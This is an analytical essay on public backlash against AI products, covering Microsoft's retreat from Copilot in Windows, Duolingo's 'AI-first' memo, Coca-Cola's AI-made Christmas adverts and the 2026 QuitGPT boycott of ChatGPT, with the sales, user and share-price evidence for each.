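Copilot spread through Windows in small steps. In March 2025 Microsoft added it to Notepad, a simple text editor, where it could summarise and rewrite text. KitGuru's *Microsoft starts removing Copilot branding from Windows 11 apps* reports that users generally disliked the addition. Microsoft also added Copilot buttons to File Explorer and other basic apps. In November 2025 Pavan Davuluri, the head of Windows, posted that Windows would become an "agentic OS", meaning an operating system in which AI programs carry out tasks for the user. Thousands of people replied, nearly all opposing the idea. A month later, *Automatically Remove AI Features From Windows 11* (Posch, 2025) described a free program that tried to remove Windows's AI features.

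In January 2026 Windows Central reported that Microsoft had paused work on new Copilot buttons for these apps and was reviewing the existing ones. On 20 March, in Microsoft's *Our commitment to Windows quality* (2026), Davuluri promised to reduce "unnecessary Copilot entry points", starting with Notepad, Photos, Widgets and the Snipping Tool. Windows Central's *Microsoft quietly scraps plans to bring Copilot to notifications and settings* reports that Microsoft also dropped two planned additions and intended to let users turn off the remaining AI features.

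In several places Microsoft removed the Copilot name but kept the function. The Copilot menu in Notepad became "writing tools" but, according to *Copilot Everything*, did the same things as before. In October 2026, *Microsoft continue de faire le tri dans Windows 11* (Claessens, 2026) reported that eight AI commands would disappear from File Explorer while their functions stayed available elsewhere. A month earlier, Microsoft had said at the IFA trade fair in Berlin that it wanted to build AI more deeply into Windows, according to *Microsoft veut moins de boutons Copilot dans Windows 11* (Claessens, 2026).

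Xbox went further. Its head, Asha Sharma, announced in May 2026 that it would begin winding down Copilot, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft is slowly phasing out Copilot from some parts of Windows 11* (2026). She said Xbox was retiring features that did not fit its new direction, which came with a leadership reshuffle.

Microsoft's reasons for withdrawing "Ask Copilot", a search box for the Windows taskbar, are less clear. The company mentioned user feedback when it removed the feature from testing in August 2026, but Windows Central's *Microsoft disables Windows 11's new "Ask Copilot" Taskbar feature* notes that it did not explain what the feedback was. Microsoft was also merging its consumer and business Copilot apps at the time, and it called the withdrawal temporary.

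Microsoft did the opposite with business customers. Ferra.ru's *Microsoft вернула ИИ-помощника Copilot в Windows 11, но не в Европе* (2026) reports that in April, under public pressure, Microsoft let people remove the Copilot app from Windows. From mid-June it began reinstalling the app on computers with the business versions of Word, Excel and its other office programs. Administrators could block this, though the settings were scattered. Computers in the European Union were exempt, and press reports suggested that competition law was the reason. If so, European law prevented an installation that complaints had not stopped elsewhere.

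Microsoft also kept adding consumer features. In November 2026 it showed Copilot finding and repairing faults on a PC, and *'Hey Copilot, Outlook.com isn't working. Can you fix that?'* (Allan, 2026) reported plenty of public scorn.

### Do buyers choose a computer for its AI?

Microsoft said in *Copilot+ PCs are the most performant Windows PCs ever built* (2025) that it had never seen a new category catch on faster, and that Copilot+ PCs made up 15% of premium-priced laptops sold in the United States in the previous holiday quarter. That figure leaves out cheaper laptops and doesn't show why people bought Copilot+ PCs. Microsoft also advertised the machines for their speed and for a battery that could last up to 22 hours of video, and it had not yet released Recall to the general public when those buyers bought them.

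Dell, which sells such laptops, was less positive in January 2026. Kevin Terwilliger, its head of product, told reporters that consumers are "not buying based on AI", according to MobileSyrup's *Dell admits consumers aren’t buying laptops for AI*. Jeff Clarke, its chief operating officer, spoke of an "unmet promise of AI". Dell had expected AI to persuade people to replace their computers, but Tech Newsday's *Dell admits AI isn’t driving PC upgrades as expected* (2026) reports that it stopped presenting its new range as "AI first". These remarks deserve some weight because a manufacturer has little reason to talk down a feature it sells, but they are executives' impressions, without sales figures to support them.

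Dell's experience also fits indifference better than distrust. Terwilliger said every product Dell was announcing had an AI chip. Buyers chose these computers for other reasons or kept their old ones, but they did not refuse them because of the chip.

The Copilot+ name seems to have gained little brand equity. Giret (2026), in *Microsoft and its PC Partners Are Phasing Out the "Copilot+" Brand*, reports that Microsoft did not use it to market its latest Surface computers. Slashdot's *Is Microsoft Quietly Killing Off Its 'Copilot+ PC' Brand?* (2026) quotes a Windows Central writer who blames the Recall affair and notes that the chipmaker Nvidia also avoided the name for a new line of PCs that met the standard. These decisions are better evidence than angry posts, because computer makers lose money if they don't use a valuable name. They can't show whether Recall ruined the name or buyers never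 cared about it, though Dell's remarks favour the second explanation.

Business demand was growing from a low level. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that customers paid for 15 million Copilot seats in its office programs, about 3% of its more than 450 million business subscriptions. Employers buy those seats, so the figure is weak evidence of whether users wanted features such as the Copilot button in Notepad.

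### What made Microsoft change course

Renaming a menu pleased some users, which suggests that they did not simply dislike AI. Microsoft seems to have bet that the brand and the clutter caused much of the annoyance. This is plausible, given how strongly the word "AI" alone affected some shoppers in the label experiments. Other users objected to having no say. Posch's readers could have ignored a button, but they wanted a program to remove the features from computers they had paid for, and a new name does not address that objection.

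Low use would have led Microsoft to many of the same decisions. The company can count how often people click each Copilot button, and it loses almost nothing by removing one that hardly anyone uses. Davuluri gave users' feedback as the reason for the changes and did not mention clicks. Removing a feature that many people used and others hated would be the clearest proof that opinion forced Microsoft to act, but none of the withdrawals in Windows is known to fit that description.

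AI was also only one of several grievances. Only one of the seven initial changes listed in Davuluri's letter concerned Copilot. The others included fewer forced restarts, a faster File Explorer and a movable taskbar, which he called one of the most common requests. Campus Technology's *Microsoft Reduces Copilot Integrations in Windows 11* (2026) attributes months of criticism to faulty updates as well as unwanted AI. Each complaint made the other worse, since a user whose file manager keeps freezing will resent the time engineers spent on a chatbot.

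SlashGear's *Microsoft Is Already Pulling Back On Its Windows Copilot AI Push* suggests another cause, the MacBook Neo, Apple's first budget laptop, which went on sale shortly before Microsoft's announcement. The timing is weak evidence, and Windows Central had reported the review of Copilot in January. But this explanation is compatible with public opinion also being a cause, because a cheap alternative makes it easier for annoyed users to leave Windows, so their annoyance can cost Microsoft more sales.

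### Why Microsoft could absorb the complaints

Switching costs are the money, time and trouble of moving to another product. They are high for an operating system because the user may have to buy a new computer, replace programs and learn new habits. For example, a hypothetical user might be willing to pay $30 a year to be rid of Copilot on a laptop that has three years left, which values the annoyance of staying at $90. Leaving now would mean giving up a laptop with perhaps $400 of use left in it and spending another $200 worth of time and money on the move, so she stays with Windows and complains.

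When the laptop wears out, the $400 no longer counts toward the cost of leaving. Over the five-year life of a new computer, the annoyance comes to $150. If the rival machine costs $300 more than a similar Windows laptop, leaving costs $500 and she stays again. If the rival machine costs the same, leaving costs only $200, and anyone who would pay more than $40 a year to avoid the annoyance will go. Losses from unpopular features would therefore appear slowly, as people replace their computers, and would depend heavily on competitors' prices.

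Microsoft annoyed its users when an unusually large number of them had reason to reconsider Windows. It ended support for Windows 10 on 14 October 2025 and urged people to upgrade or buy a new PC. Even so, there is no good public evidence that Copilot or Recall drove a noticeable number of users away from Windows. A few thousand hostile replies is a small number compared with its hundreds of millions of users. A fall in market share would also be hard to attribute to AI, because faulty updates and Apple's prices would have driven users away too.

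Mozilla's users can leave more easily than Microsoft's. They can replace Firefox, its free web browser, in minutes and take their bookmarks with them. When many of them objected in December 2025 to plans for an "AI browser", Mozilla promised a way to turn off all the AI features, and in February 2026 it added a single switch that blocks current and future ones. Microsoft, by comparison, made Recall removable and withdrew buttons one by one. This difference fits the idea that companies offer more choice when customers can leave easily. But this is only one pair of companies, and Mozilla also has a reputation for protecting privacy, which refusing to offer an off switch would have damaged.

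Employees who dislike Copilot usually do not choose their company's software. To switch, an employer that has built its work around Windows and Excel would have to retrain its staff and convert years of files, and it is unlikely to do that over an app its administrators can block. That may explain why Microsoft could remove Copilot buttons from consumers' photo app and install Copilot on office computers in the same year.

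During the dispute, Microsoft's shares lost 10% in one day in January 2026, or about $400 billion according to Tom's Guide's *Microsoft is reportedly 'pulling back' on stuffing Windows 11 with AI*. The article presented the fall as a sign that Wall Street agreed with the users, but it also attributed the fall to investors' disappointment with the returns on AI spending. Microsoft had just published its quarterly results, so an event study of that day would measure the reaction to all the news in them. Investors who doubt that data centres will pay for themselves may share the users' conclusion that there is too much AI, but they reached it by looking at Microsoft's costs and growth, and removing AI features from apps like Notepad would not have changed their minds.

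## Duolingo and Coca-Cola: brands criticised for using AI

Microsoft sells AI under its own name, whereas Duolingo, which runs a language-learning app, and Coca-Cola are AI adopters, and so customers of AI developers. A developer loses a sale if criticism makes an adopter stop using AI. If the adopter only stops talking about AI, the developer still gets paid and loses at most the publicity of having a famous customer.

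### The "AI-first" memo

On 28 April 2025, Duolingo's chief executive, Luis von Ahn, posted on LinkedIn an email he had just sent to all employees (Braun, *Duolingo’s CEO outlined his plan to become an ‘AI-first’ company*, 2025). He wrote that Duolingo would "gradually stop using contractors to do work that AI can handle" (Davis, *‘Continuing to Hire’*, 2025). He also wrote that "the worst thing you can do is wait" (THE Journal, *Duolingo Goes AI-First in Push for Scalable Learning*, 2025), and compared the decision to Duolingo's early bet on mobile phones in 2012.

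*Duolingo's "AI-First" Controversy*, from Know Your Meme, describes a "mass unfollowing" campaign by users against the company. Unfollowing an account is easy, and people can do it while still using the app. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) found it hard to tell how much the anger, which was strongest on TikTok, threatened the business and how much of it came from a loud minority. He noted that it was serious enough for von Ahn to post again.

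In that second post, in May, von Ahn wrote that he did not see AI as replacing what employees do and that Duolingo was hiring as fast as before. Ivanova (2025), in *Duolingo CEO walks back AI-first comments*, treated this as a retreat. In August, von Ahn said the memo "did not give enough context" and that the company had never laid off full-time staff (Coacci, 2025, *Duolingo CEO admits his controversial AI memo ‘did not give enough context’*). He also said the memo had not been controversial inside the company (Ha, 2025, *Duolingo CEO says controversial AI memo was misunderstood*), although Davis had described weeks of pushback both internally and online.

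These assurances covered employees, not the contractors mentioned in the sentence that drew much of the criticism. Von Ahn also still wanted staff to learn to use AI as soon as possible. He changed his description of the plan much more than the plan itself, so the apology posed little risk to a developer selling AI to Duolingo.

### What happened to Duolingo's users

Duolingo reports daily active users, the number of people who use the app on an average day. The 2026 figures in the table come from Pulse 2.0's *Duolingo* (2026) and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Duolingo Q3 2026* (2026), and the 2025 growth rates come from Duolingo (2025). The 2025 totals are calculated from the 2026 totals and the growth reported in 2026.

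| Quarter | Daily users | Growth over a year | Revenue | Growth over a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | about 50.3 million | 36% | about $272 million | 41% |
| April–June 2026 | 58.7 million | 23% | $298.5 million | 18% |
| July–September 2026 | 64.9 million | 29% | $309 million | 14% |

The same calculation gives about 47.7 million daily users for April to June 2025, when the anger was at its height. Duolingo therefore gained about 2.6 million in the following quarter. A boycott could have occurred without being visible in these totals. If half a million people, about 1% of the total, had quit in protest, growth at that pace would have replaced them in under three weeks.

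Duolingo's daily user growth slowed after the memo. Daily users rose by 40% or more over the first nine months of 2025 taken together, so growth in the first half must have been well above the third quarter's 36%. By early 2026 it was below 23%, since 24/7 Wall St. describes the autumn figure as the second acceleration in a row. Part of the slowdown is due to the larger user base, to which each new user adds a smaller percentage. Duolingo gained about 13.3 million daily users in the year to the third quarter of 2025 and about 14.6 million in the following year.

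The worldwide total is also an imprecise measure of a backlash that took place largely on English-language social media, because growth elsewhere could have hidden a loss in the United States. On Duolingo's earnings call in November 2025, an analyst asked how close the company was to getting its American marketing "back on track". In an answer about overall growth, von Ahn mentioned a partnership that had brought in many users in Asia.

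An unfollowing campaign could do the most damage to Duolingo's marketing. The company reaches many people cheaply through its own social media posts. A user who unfollows the account may keep the app but will no longer share those posts with friends who don't have it, so Duolingo would lose future users even if nobody cancelled. If this happened, it doesn't seem to have lasted. By the second quarter of 2026, people were seeing Duolingo's unpaid posts more than a billion times a quarter, and the share of users it retained had reached a record.

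The 2026 recovery may look somewhat better than it is. Management credited part of the spring growth to a one-time Streak Revival campaign (a streak is a run of consecutive days of practice). Duolingo has also set aside $11.4 million towards a staff bonus that depends on year-end growth in daily users, which gives all employees a reason to raise that number. Paid subscribers, who bring in most of the revenue, grew by 17% in the second quarter, more slowly than daily users.

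### Why Duolingo's shares fell

Coacci put Duolingo's value at $16.8 billion in August 2025. By 4 November 2026 it was worth roughly $7 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Duolingo (DUOL) Surges 7.8% After Q3 2026 Earnings Hit EDGAR* (2026). Someone arguing that an AI backlash destroys shareholder value could attribute this fall of about 58% to the memo.

The dates make that claim hard to defend. Coacci's article appeared sixteen weeks after the memo, when investors had already seen the anger and von Ahn's first attempt to calm it. The backlash could explain the later fall only if investors learned afterwards that it was hurting the company more than they had assumed. An event study of the memo itself would not help much either, because Duolingo made several AI announcements in the same few days.

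Revenue rose while the company's value fell, so the whole fall came from investors paying less for each dollar of revenue. In August 2025 they paid about 15 times annual revenue (calculated as four times the quarterly figure), and in November 2026 less than 6 times. The high starting multiple was one cause of the fall, because at 15 times revenue even a modest cut in the growth forecast can greatly reduce a company's value.

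Investors had at least two reasons to make such a cut. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the investor newsletter sergeycyw, in *ChatGPT-5 Changed the Game*, asked whether Duolingo could still defend its "moat" (whatever keeps competitors from taking its customers). The worry was that people would learn languages from a general chatbot instead. That assumes people will trust a chatbot enough to replace their teacher with it, which is nearly the opposite of a fear of consumer distrust. Because GPT-5 came out before Coacci's article, it can explain the later fall only to the extent that the worry grew.

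Duolingo also put user growth ahead of revenue. In the third quarter of 2025, revenue was growing faster than daily users. By the second quarter of 2026, daily users were growing faster than revenue, and bookings, which include subscriptions paid for in advance, were up only 8%. StockStory (2026) reports that the shares dropped 12% that August after the company forecast slightly less revenue for the next quarter than analysts expected. The shares fell even though Duolingo had just announced faster user growth, which suggests that investors were not mainly afraid of a boycott.

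None of the 58% fall can be confidently attributed to the backlash, but a rough calculation shows the possible scale. If daily users had grown by 36% again in the year to the third quarter of 2026, instead of 29%, Duolingo would have 68.4 million, about 5% more than it has. If the backlash caused that whole shortfall, and the company's value rose in proportion to its users, the missing users would be worth about $0.4 billion, or 4% of the $9.8 billion fall. The true figure could be higher if the anger made investors expect slower growth for years, but it could easily be zero.

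### Coca-Cola's AI-made Christmas adverts

For Christmas 2024, Coca-Cola used generative AI to remake "Holidays Are Coming", its 1995 advert of red lorries driving through the snow. Small text shown for a few seconds near the beginning disclosed the use of AI. MediaPost's *Not Everyone Hated That AI-Generated Coca-Cola Holiday Ad* reports that the YouTube comments were largely negative and that Coca-Cola then hid them. One popular comment called the advert "the most soulless commercial possible". Many artists and advertising professionals were just as critical.

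Coca-Cola released another AI-generated Christmas advert in 2025, showing animals watching its lorries. *Coca‑Cola Refreshes Givers of the Season, Embraces AI-Powered Storytelling* (2025) names two San Francisco studios, Secret Level and Silverside AI, as the company's partners. Five AI specialists produced and refined more than 70,000 video clips in 30 days, according to a company video described in The Grocer. Pratik Thakar, Coca-Cola's head of generative AI, said the craftsmanship was ten times better than the year before. A video editor quoted in the same article thought such adverts made brands "look cheap".

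Creative Bloq's *Everybody's talking about the controversial Coca-Cola Christmas ad* (2025) complained that the advert's lorry changed shape from frame to frame. It cites Sprout Social, a social media analytics company, which counted 38,752 messages and more than 735,000 engagements, over twice as many as for the next most discussed Christmas advert, from the British retailer John Lewis. Engagements include likes and shares of all kinds, so the count measures how much attention the advert got but is weak evidence of how many people hated it.

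### What the audience tests measured

The research company System1, which scores adverts on a viewer panel's emotional reactions, gave Coca-Cola's AI adverts 5.9 stars in both years, the highest score its system allows. *AI or No AI, Coke Gets the Christmas Love*, System1's account of the 2025 test, reports that a few comments criticised AI but a large majority simply enjoyed the animals. Its senior vice-president Andrew Tindall slightly overstated these results when he said that nobody reacted negatively "or even mentions AI", as quoted in Powell's *A Coke and a (weirdly perfect) smile*.

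iSpot tested "Silver Santa", another of the 2024 adverts with AI visuals. It found that 68% of viewers expressed an intention to buy, 8 points above the past year's norm for soft drinks, and that negative comments made up 8% of the total. Both companies sell advert testing to advertisers, and System1's article ends by inviting readers to try its product. A surprising result about a famous advert is good publicity for them. That is no reason to think they invented the scores, but it is a reason to look closely at what the scores measure.

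System1's ratings are weak evidence that AI did no harm to the advert. The original "Holidays Are Coming" also received 5.9 stars, and when both versions get the top mark, the test cannot show whether one is better. MediaPost also notes that some viewers may have mistaken the remake for the advert they had loved since childhood, and so partly rated their own memories. In a separate comparison, Search Engine Journal reports that the AI versions held more attention than the average advert but less than a 2020 version of the classic.

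System1 did not tell its viewers in 2024 that AI had made the advert. The online critics knew, and many of them objected to its use. System1's viewers were therefore judging whether the film was charming, while the critics were judging whether Coca-Cola should have made it that way. Someone could enjoy the advert and then object after learning how it was made. The experiments on AI labels suggest that some would, since telling people about the AI often reduced their interest in an advert they otherwise liked. Tindall seems to agree, because he advised brands to keep their use of AI low-key.

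Sales would be better evidence than star ratings. Islam ElDessouky, Coca-Cola's head of creative strategy, told Food Dive in 2025 that AI was delivering "the business results", but he gave no sales figure. Even excellent December sales would prove little about the AI film's effect, because the same campaign included a traditional film, a lorry tour and shop displays. To isolate that effect, Coca-Cola would have to show the AI film in some randomly chosen regions and a conventional one in the rest, and compare sales.

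### Fairer comparisons of AI and human adverts

System1 and the marketing company Jellyfish found that 18 AI-assisted adverts averaged 3.4 stars, against 2.3 for more than 123,000 traditional ones, according to Marketing Edge. The comparison overstates AI's advantage if somebody chose the 18 because they were interesting, while the traditional group includes all the uninteresting adverts in the database too.

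Ipsos' *AI Ads Are Good Enough* (2026) describes a better-designed test, run with Syracuse University, of 20 adverts for major brands among 3,000 Americans. Half the adverts used no AI and half were made entirely by AI, with the same brands and brief. Peruta (2026), in *Research*, reporting on what appears to be the same study, concludes that the AI adverts performed worse even when viewers could not tell them apart. Ipsos sells advert testing, but that gives it no obvious reason to prefer this result. If the result holds up, the AI adverts were less good, and distrust can't be the whole problem, because people can't mark an advert down for AI they haven't noticed.

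Researchers at the Technical University of Munich, Columbia and Harvard studied something closer to real behaviour, analysing over 16 billion appearances of online display adverts from 7,000 advertisers. They found that AI adverts performed as well as or better than human-made ones. AI adverts that people took for human work got more clicks than both human-made adverts and AI adverts that looked artificial. Adverts that pass for human work may simply be better made, so the appearance of AI may not be what put people off. These findings also conflict with Peruta's less than they appear to, because a display advert only needs to get clicks, while a brand film is meant to shape how people feel about the company.

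Kantar also sells advert tests, and its *Rethinking AI-generated advertising* is consistent with the Munich result. More than 40% of the adverts that used AI unobtrusively reached Kantar's top tier for memorable branding, while AI adverts with distracting or unnatural images did worse. The University of Mississippi's *Ole Miss Study Explores Why Some AI Ads Fail While Others Succeed* (2026) contrasts the 2025 Christmas advert with Create Real Magic, a 2023 Coca-Cola platform that consumers enjoyed. It advises advertisers to match their use of AI to the theme, and by that standard AI was a poor fit for a Christmas advert about human warmth.

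### Coca-Cola's return to live action

In November 2026 Coca-Cola released the holiday campaign "Enjoy Joy", in which real actors share meals and seasonal activities. Kelly (2026), in *Coca-Cola pivots from divisive AI-generated ads for holiday campaign*, and Crawford (2026), in *Coca-Cola and Hershey focus on human connection for holidays*, both present it as a change of direction after two years of criticism. Reason Why's *Coca-Cola renuncia a la IA en su anuncio de Navidad* (2026) attributes the change to a lukewarm public reception. Coca-Cola's own announcement, *It’s Beginning to Look a Lot Like Coca‑Cola* (2026), does not mention AI or give a reason for the change.

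Criticism probably played a part. A year earlier ElDessouky had said "We're going to keep going at it" and had called the AI remake one of the best-tested adverts in the company's history. On test scores alone, Coca-Cola had good reason to make a third. But the company may also have tired of remaking the same film, and its 2025 campaign already included a traditional advert to build on. Coca-Cola also kept using AI elsewhere. In October 2026, *Fanta's AI slop Halloween advert is a real horror show* (Foley, 2026) attacked an AI advert for another of its drinks. Coca-Cola seems to have removed AI from the advert people care about most and kept it where fewer people would complain.

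Some brands now promote human work as an attraction in itself. Creative Bloq's *Prada's hand-drawn holiday campaign is an utter joy* recommends the campaign as a lesson for Coca-Cola. The magazine is written for designers and illustrators, who have a stake in hand-drawn work, and the article doesn't show that the campaign increased Prada's sales. Crawford cites the trend-tracking company Spate, which expects openness about how things are made to become central to trust, though "AI slop" has low popularity in Spate's own search data. The closest measured result comes from the car-sales experiment, in which a label crediting human editors was associated with more purchases. A promise to avoid AI might have a similar effect, but it would also commit the brand to paying for human work as AI gets cheaper and better.

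### When the critics speak for the buyers

Many of Coca-Cola's loudest critics were artists and advertising people, who notice when a lorry changes shape and whose income AI threatens. Someone who buys a bottle at a petrol station has neither reason to object, and may never learn how the company made the advert. Comments under a video are therefore a poor guide to sales in this case. Thakar's rule was that the adverts were worth continuing if most consumers liked them, which is sensible as long as those who dislike them aren't the most valuable customers.

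That condition may not hold among young people. iSpot found that viewers aged 16 to 20 responded notably less well to "Silver Santa" and were less likely to keep watching, though they still showed strong positive emotions. Soft-drink companies want customers that young because they may keep buying for fifty years. The average score across all adults can stay excellent even if the youngest group loses interest.

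Duolingo's critics were closer to its business, since many of them used the app and the company relied on them to spread its posts. But quitting over a memo about contractors meant giving up their lessons, which the memo had not made any worse. Bud Light's and Tesla's critics included many customers who could buy a similar product elsewhere and felt that using the brand in public reflected on them. In those cases, online anger predicted sales fairly well.

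The most likely response from AI developers' customers is to use AI without publicising it. If adverts do best when nobody notices the AI in them, advertisers have good reason to keep paying for AI but stop promoting their use of it, at least where the law doesn't require a label.

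## The ChatGPT boycott of February and March 2026

In late February 2026, many Americans urged each other to delete ChatGPT because its maker, OpenAI, had signed an agreement with the US military. This protest targeted an AI developer directly, whereas people who objected to AI at Duolingo or Coca-Cola could at most punish a developer's customer. It also left a much better record of behaviour than the anger over Duolingo's "AI-first" memo or Coca-Cola's Christmas adverts, because several research firms estimate app downloads and use every day.

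### From a Pentagon dispute to QuitGPT

Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, had been the only company of its kind approved for use in classified military systems, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*. It refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded access for "all lawful purposes" and threatened to end the contract and label the company a security risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the terms.

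On Friday 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months. Hegseth said he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label that usually applies to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Hours later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement between his company and the Pentagon. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the agreement was worth up to $200 million and that Altman had earlier supported Anthropic's stand.

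Critics accused OpenAI of opportunism and spread the message "Cancel ChatGPT" on Reddit and X. Some posted guides to deleting an account and moving to Claude. An Instagram account called quitGPT gained about 10,000 followers after the news, and a Reddit post about the deal drew 30,000 upvotes, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). The QuitGPT campaign also organised a protest outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. In June it was still urging people to delete the app, and *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) described it as youth-led.

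### The weekend in app-store data

The most quoted figures come from the research firm Sensor Tower, whose analyst Lee (2026) listed them a few days later in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*. Each percentage in the table is a change from the day before.

| In the United States | Friday 27 February | Saturday 28 February | Sunday 1 March | Average daily change, previous 30 days |
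|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT uninstalls | – | +295% | – | +9% |
| ChatGPT downloads | +14% | −13% | −5% | +2% |
| ChatGPT daily users | – | −13% | −5% | – |
| ChatGPT one-star reviews | – | +775% | +100% | – |
| Claude downloads | +37% | +51% | – | – |
| Claude daily users | +12% | +5% | +8% | – |

Claude's downloads doubled in two days, and on Saturday the app reached first place in Apple's US App Store, up from 124th a month earlier.

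The usual figure of 9% for uninstalls is the average change from one day to the next, not the share of users who delete the app. Uninstalls can't have grown steadily by 9% a day, because they would have multiplied thirteenfold in a month, so the number must normally jump up and down. An average of daily percentages exaggerates such jumps. For example, a fall by half followed by a doubling averages +25%, although uninstalls end up where they started. Lee also gives a steadier comparison: from 28 February to 3 March, daily US uninstalls averaged three times their level in the previous 30 days.

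Downloads rose 14% on Friday, then fell 13% on Saturday and 5% on Sunday, leaving Sunday's total only about 6% below Thursday's.

Some of the drop in ChatGPT use was a weekend effect. Visits to its website were 17% lower on Sunday 1 March than on Monday 23 February, but people who use a chatbot for work use it less on Sundays. The app had only 2% fewer daily users than the previous week. Visits to Claude's website rose 6% between the same two days despite the weekend, so that figure understates its growth.

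### How many people left

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people deleted the app. Lee gives a count only for one-star reviews, which passed 5,000 on Monday 2 March, up 480% from Sunday. If all the review figures belong to one series, there were about 860 on Sunday, 430 on Saturday and 50 on Friday, so Saturday's 775% rise would amount to fewer than 400 extra reviews.

The research firms also disagree. Sensor Tower estimated that Claude's downloads rose by 51% on Saturday, while Appfigures, a competing firm, estimated a rise of 88% and had Claude passing ChatGPT that day, according to Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026). Sensor Tower had Claude passing ChatGPT on Monday. Both firms' estimates show an increase, but the exact percentages are less reliable than the headlines implied.

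People who delete the ChatGPT app keep their accounts and can still use the website, and OpenAI keeps charging subscribers until they cancel. When a free user leaves, OpenAI loses only a possible future subscriber and a viewer for the adverts it had begun to show.

By its own count, QuitGPT had more than 1.5 million supporters. The count included people who had cancelled a subscription, shared a boycott message or registered on the campaign's website. A week later, Bhargava (2026) wrote in *The Wildly Effective #QuitGPT Movement May be the Easiest Boycott* that more than 2.5 million people had chosen to delete ChatGPT and switch. If that number also came from the campaign, some of those people had only shared a post.

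On the day of the Pentagon deal, OpenAI announced 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million paying subscribers (PPC Land, 2026). The campaign's 1.5 million would be less than 0.2% of the users. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* called the boycott "a rounding error in OpenAI's business" and argued that the company would have to lose that many subscribers every month for a year before the loss came up in a quarterly earnings discussion. This understates the possible damage if all 1.5 million were subscribers, because they would be about 3% of the total, and losing that many every month for a year would remove 18 million.

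The Pentagon agreement could pay OpenAI up to $200 million in total, about as much as 830,000 subscribers pay in a year at $20 a month. If 1.7% of its subscribers had left for a year, OpenAI would have lost more in subscriptions than it gained from the deal. The campaign's count is consistent with a loss of that size, but also with a far smaller one. The comparison leaves out the cost of serving subscribers and the Pentagon, as well as any later military work the deal might lead to.

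### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI amended the agreement within three days. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, had ruled out three uses of OpenAI's models: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But the contract allowed "all lawful purposes", the phrase at the centre of Anthropic's refusal. OpenAI argued that running its models only in the cloud, behind its own safety software and with its own security-cleared staff involved, would make its limits more secure than those in Anthropic's earlier contract. On surveillance, the contract prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which left open how much constrained monitoring it would permit.

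The amendment of 2 March states that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, including tracking people with personal data bought from companies. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Altman wrote that OpenAI had been trying to calm the dispute but the deal "just looked opportunistic and sloppy", as quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

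Tech Policy Press asked what the new wording's ban on "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance means for Americans whose data the government collects incidentally as part of a large dataset. The Intercept (2026) wrote that OpenAI's muddled messages had only raised more questions about its willingness to do the government's bidding. OpenAI kept the contract, and the terms on weapons did not change because the new wording dealt only with surveillance.

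The boycott probably hastened the amendment, but OpenAI also had to answer critics of the vague wording and its own employees, whom Altman was planning to face at a company-wide meeting the next day. By OpenAI's own account, the amendment denied the department nothing it wanted, since the company had already said that the department considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. By changing the text of a contract, OpenAI still went further than Duolingo, whose chief executive mostly changed his description of a plan.

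### Whether Claude kept its new users

Claude's gains lasted for months after the weekend. Apptopia's monthly briefs, *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), estimate how daily users in the United States are divided among the main chatbot apps.

| Month | ChatGPT | Google's Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 69.1% | 14.7% | – |
| August 2025 | 57% | about 13% | – |
| January 2026 | 45.3% | 25.2% | 1.5% |
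| February 2026 | 42% | about 25% | nearly 4% |
| March 2026 | 38.7% | about 25% | 10% |
| April 2026 | 38.1% | about 25% | 13.1% |

Claude's share reached 16.6% in July and slipped to 14.4% in August, according to Apptopia. By then its daily users were 12.4% below their June peak, and its monthly downloads were 57% below their March peak. Part of the decline was market-wide, but Claude lost 7% of its daily users in August while the category lost 3.4%. Six months after the boycott, Claude's share was still more than three times its February level.

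Visits to Claude's website also rose, from 203 million in January to 824 million in April, and stayed close to 950 million a month from May to August, according to estimates by the research firm Similarweb reported in *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026). The share of new users who were still visiting after six months rose from 25% to 45%. Because the data ended in August, the 45% can only describe people who had joined by about the time of the boycott, and it doesn't separate those who joined in protest from those who joined for other reasons.

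There were plenty of other reasons for Claude's growth. In February, Anthropic ran Super Bowl adverts mocking OpenAI for putting adverts in ChatGPT. Claude ranked 42nd in the App Store before they ran. Apptopia noted in its March brief that the app had been climbing since late January, and credited "product advancement and app install campaigns" more than support for Anthropic against the government. Claude's share rose to about two and a half times its previous level in February, nearly all of it before the OpenAI deal, and by about the same factor again in March.

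Still, growth at that rate gets harder as an app gets bigger, and the March increase involved many more people. Claude had 7.4 million American downloads that month, nearly three times as many as in February. Tom Grant, Apptopia's head of research, said the jump looked "like a step function, not a trend line". The dispute very likely brought Claude many users it would otherwise have gained later or not at all. Claude's quality then gave them a reason to stay, which may be why this surge lasted, whereas the buycott of Goya's beans ended in three weeks.

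### Whether ChatGPT's share fell

ChatGPT's share of daily users fell by about 3.3 percentage points in March, the same as in February, when the boycott covered only the last day of the month. The share fell by an average of 2.5 points a month between August 2025 and February 2026, and by about 2 points a month between February and April. These figures do not show that the boycott drove away many regular users beyond those ChatGPT was already losing. In June the share rose for the first time in eleven months, but only because other apps lost users faster.

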